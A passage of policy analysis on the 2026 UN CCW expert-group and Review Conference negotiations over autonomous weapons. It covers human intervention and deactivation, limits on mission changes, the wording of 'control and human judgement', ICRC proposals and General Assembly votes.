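
Another measure would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. A drone sent to find tanks in a valley could not switch to hunting trucks in the next village. If it lost its communications link, it would have to keep to its original mission, because nobody could authorise a new one. The measure would not prevent the drone from mistaking a bus for a tank.

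It also matters which human approves a change. Belgium pointed out in September 2026 that, under the wording then being discussed, someone working for a weapon's manufacturer could approve a new mission proposed by the weapon. Belgium wanted a person operating the system to approve it instead.

### The argument over intervening during an attack

By the GGE's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the wording of the deactivation measure no longer included "and/or". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the measure as "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon and urges states to keep it. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 1 September debate, shows wide disagreement among states.

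The United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner", because IHL sets no general time limit on how long a weapon may operate. It proposed that states should, where feasible, deactivate a weapon once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated". This wording comes from the CCW's rules on mines. It suits a mine left behind after a battle better than a mistaken attack, because a drone diving on the wrong truck may still be serving its general military purpose.

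However, the United States proposed a separate measure "to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene. Of the proposals made that day, this came closest to describing a veto. It would have applied only where feasible and where existing law made it necessary, and the American delegate said intervening is sometimes not feasible.

China wanted developers to include "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed. Its delegate noted that some small weapons deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. China's proposal is much looser than its 2022 standard for acceptable weapons, which requires that people be able to suspend them at any time. China also feared that the limit on mission changes could imply constant human control.

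States disagreed most sharply over an Irish proposal that would have required people to be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore answered that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland said that every weapon has a point of no return after which no person can abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's own software could still abort it.

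Finland's suggestion would help only if the software recognised the problem, for example if children came into view after the link failed.

Norway thought that Singapore had read too much into Ireland's words. It took them to mean that people would not need to control the weapon constantly, but would have to be able to apply a new judgement to it whenever the law required one. Norway cited the duty of constant care in Article 57 to argue that a decision made before launch is sometimes, but not always, enough.

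Pakistan gave the clearest explanation of what was at stake. A commander can take great care and still have no way to affect what the weapon does next. If the law requires only care, that commander has complied, whatever the weapon does. But if the law requires the ability to intervene, the weapon must have some working means of doing so.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

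States also disagreed over the word order of "human judgement and control", which the December draft required. Belgium called that wording a compromise by countries that had wanted "meaningful human control". The final report uses "control and human judgement". A Korean observer wrote in OhmyNews that the United States was the leading supporter of the change, followed by the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred the original.

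In the original order, "human" seems to apply to both nouns. Israel argued that readers could take the combined phrase to require a person to keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom wanted to allow non-human controls, as long as people make the legal judgements.

The United States had already objected in 2025, when it opposed joining the terms "in a single package" because states understood them differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". This is the standard Pakistan objected to, under which a careful commander does not need the power to intervene.

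Supporters of the original order worried that "control" alone could mean a machine controlling itself. Egypt warned that an army might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device. A drone with a programmed boundary would then be under "control" even if no person could reach it.

Ireland and Norway won a partial concession. OhmyNews quotes a sentence in the final report that requires people to judge which measures are needed to comply with IHL and "to implement such measures in practice". In OhmyNews's view, this increases commanders' responsibility, for example to make sure a drone can stop if civilians appear.

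The sentence could require that in some attacks, but it is considerably weaker than Ireland's proposal. A commander might decide that the law requires only a small search area and a short flight, program both before launch, and have no power over the drone afterwards. Ireland's wording would have made that much harder to justify.

### What the final report kept and lost

In its final report, the GGE agreed for the first time on a full set of elements for a possible instrument. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the report as non-binding. The report is dated 4 September 2026, but diplomats stopped the clock that evening and adopted it early on 5 September.

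Accounts of the report do not make clear whether the deactivation measure survived. Deactivation was not among the missing elements that France listed a week later in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, or among the deletions mentioned in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which suggests that some version remained. But Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and OhmyNews reports that states deleted or weakened many of the specifics.

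The limit on weapons changing their own missions seems to be gone, since France said it was missing. It was probably removed in the last hours, because on the afternoon of the 4th Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters.

The report also dropped the requirement for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This language had been removed once before, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked in January for its return. The July draft restored it. On 3 September the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept it with added explanations, while acknowledging that some states did not see these as agreed terms in IHL, but it was removed before the report was adopted.

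This loss matters most for weapons that nobody can recall, because a text that is weak on both predictability and intervention gives people little protection from them. The chair later told states that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which is a looser requirement.

Human Rights Watch adds that Russia and the United States helped weaken the text, and that the final version no longer refers to design and development. This omission is a serious gap for a veto, because a commander cannot add a radio link or an abort function to a drone on the day of an attack. The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some states rejected "shall" in that paragraph because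 they considered it treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is fairly broad. In a statement recorded by the United Nations shortly before adoption, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can either wait for approval or attack by itself would therefore count, and its maker could not avoid the rules by adding an approval mode.

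The definition also distinguishes weapons whose users have chosen a "specific group of targets". Pakistan, the Red Cross and others preferred "group of specific targets", fearing that an army could treat everyone matching a profile, such as people in khaki carrying long objects, as a specific group. The chair answered that the phrase means a group the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. This answer largely meets the objection, but an explanation in the meeting record is easier to ignore than a clear definition.

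Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal duties and does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Many supporters of stronger rules agree with the second point, and Norway and Bulgaria made similar statements. The Red Cross told the GGE that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not always mean controlling the weapon directly. These supporters differ from Türkiye mainly over whether the new text should add anything to existing law.

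### The Red Cross's proposed bans

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and autonomous weapons that target people. The ban proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) covers weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same test that the Mine Ban Treaty uses for antipersonnel mines.

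The second ban would apparently apply even to weapons with a human veto, such as a sentry gun that shoots intruders by itself unless a soldier stops it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which using such weapons would not seriously risk breaking the law, partly because they might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire them.

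The remaining weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank rarely changes status, whereas a bus carrying troops is a military target but may be back in civilian use by the time a drone finds it. This limit would reduce the need for a last-minute veto, although crews can surrender and software can still mistake a bus for a tank. Since 2021, the ICRC has therefore also called for humans to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

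The rule on targets would have prohibited the attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, because propane tanks at a gas station are not military by nature. If the V2U attacked only army vehicles, it would comply with this rule, but its makers would still have to show that its behaviour was predictable.

The GGE's final report does not include the ban on targeting people, and apparently does not include the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC had complained in August that both were missing from the draft.

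### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and agreed early on the 21st to give the GGE two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a treaty.

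The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The change helps opponents of a treaty, since the instrument that states develop could be a political declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate watered down.

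Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions. It accepts that human control helps armies comply with international humanitarian law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. The United States asked for several years of detailed legal and technical work, with states voluntarily sharing how they apply the law.

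China supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. It favours the phrase "human control" more than the United States does, but resisted several measures that would give the phrase substance. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* similarly finds that China commits rhetorically to human control while leaving ample room for interpretation.

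In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement predates Donald Trump's return to office and does not cover drones or other conventional weapons.

Austria and South Africa argued in September that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not be enough. France was willing to negotiate but would accept less to keep everyone involved. It also wanted experts to revisit the limits on mission changes, so some of what the GGE dropped may return in the next two years of talks.

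### Votes in the General Assembly

Support for new rules looks much stronger in the UN General Assembly, where no state can block a resolution alone. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC says the resolution calls for negotiating an instrument. Similar resolutions won 164 votes in the committee in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and against the 2025 one.

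These numbers overstate support for a treaty. The resolutions are not binding, and the earlier ones asked mainly for a report and further consultations. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations on the GGE's text. Seventy of them belong to the CCW and make up 55% of its members, but the CCW does not take votes.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with antipersonnel mines in 1997 after the CCW had agreed only on restrictions. They would not need Russian or American consent and could require a working means of stopping an attack. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty and might stay out of this one too. India, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A treaty could lead its members to fit abort functions to their own drones,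 but if Russia did not join, it would not have to put a modem back in its V2U drone.
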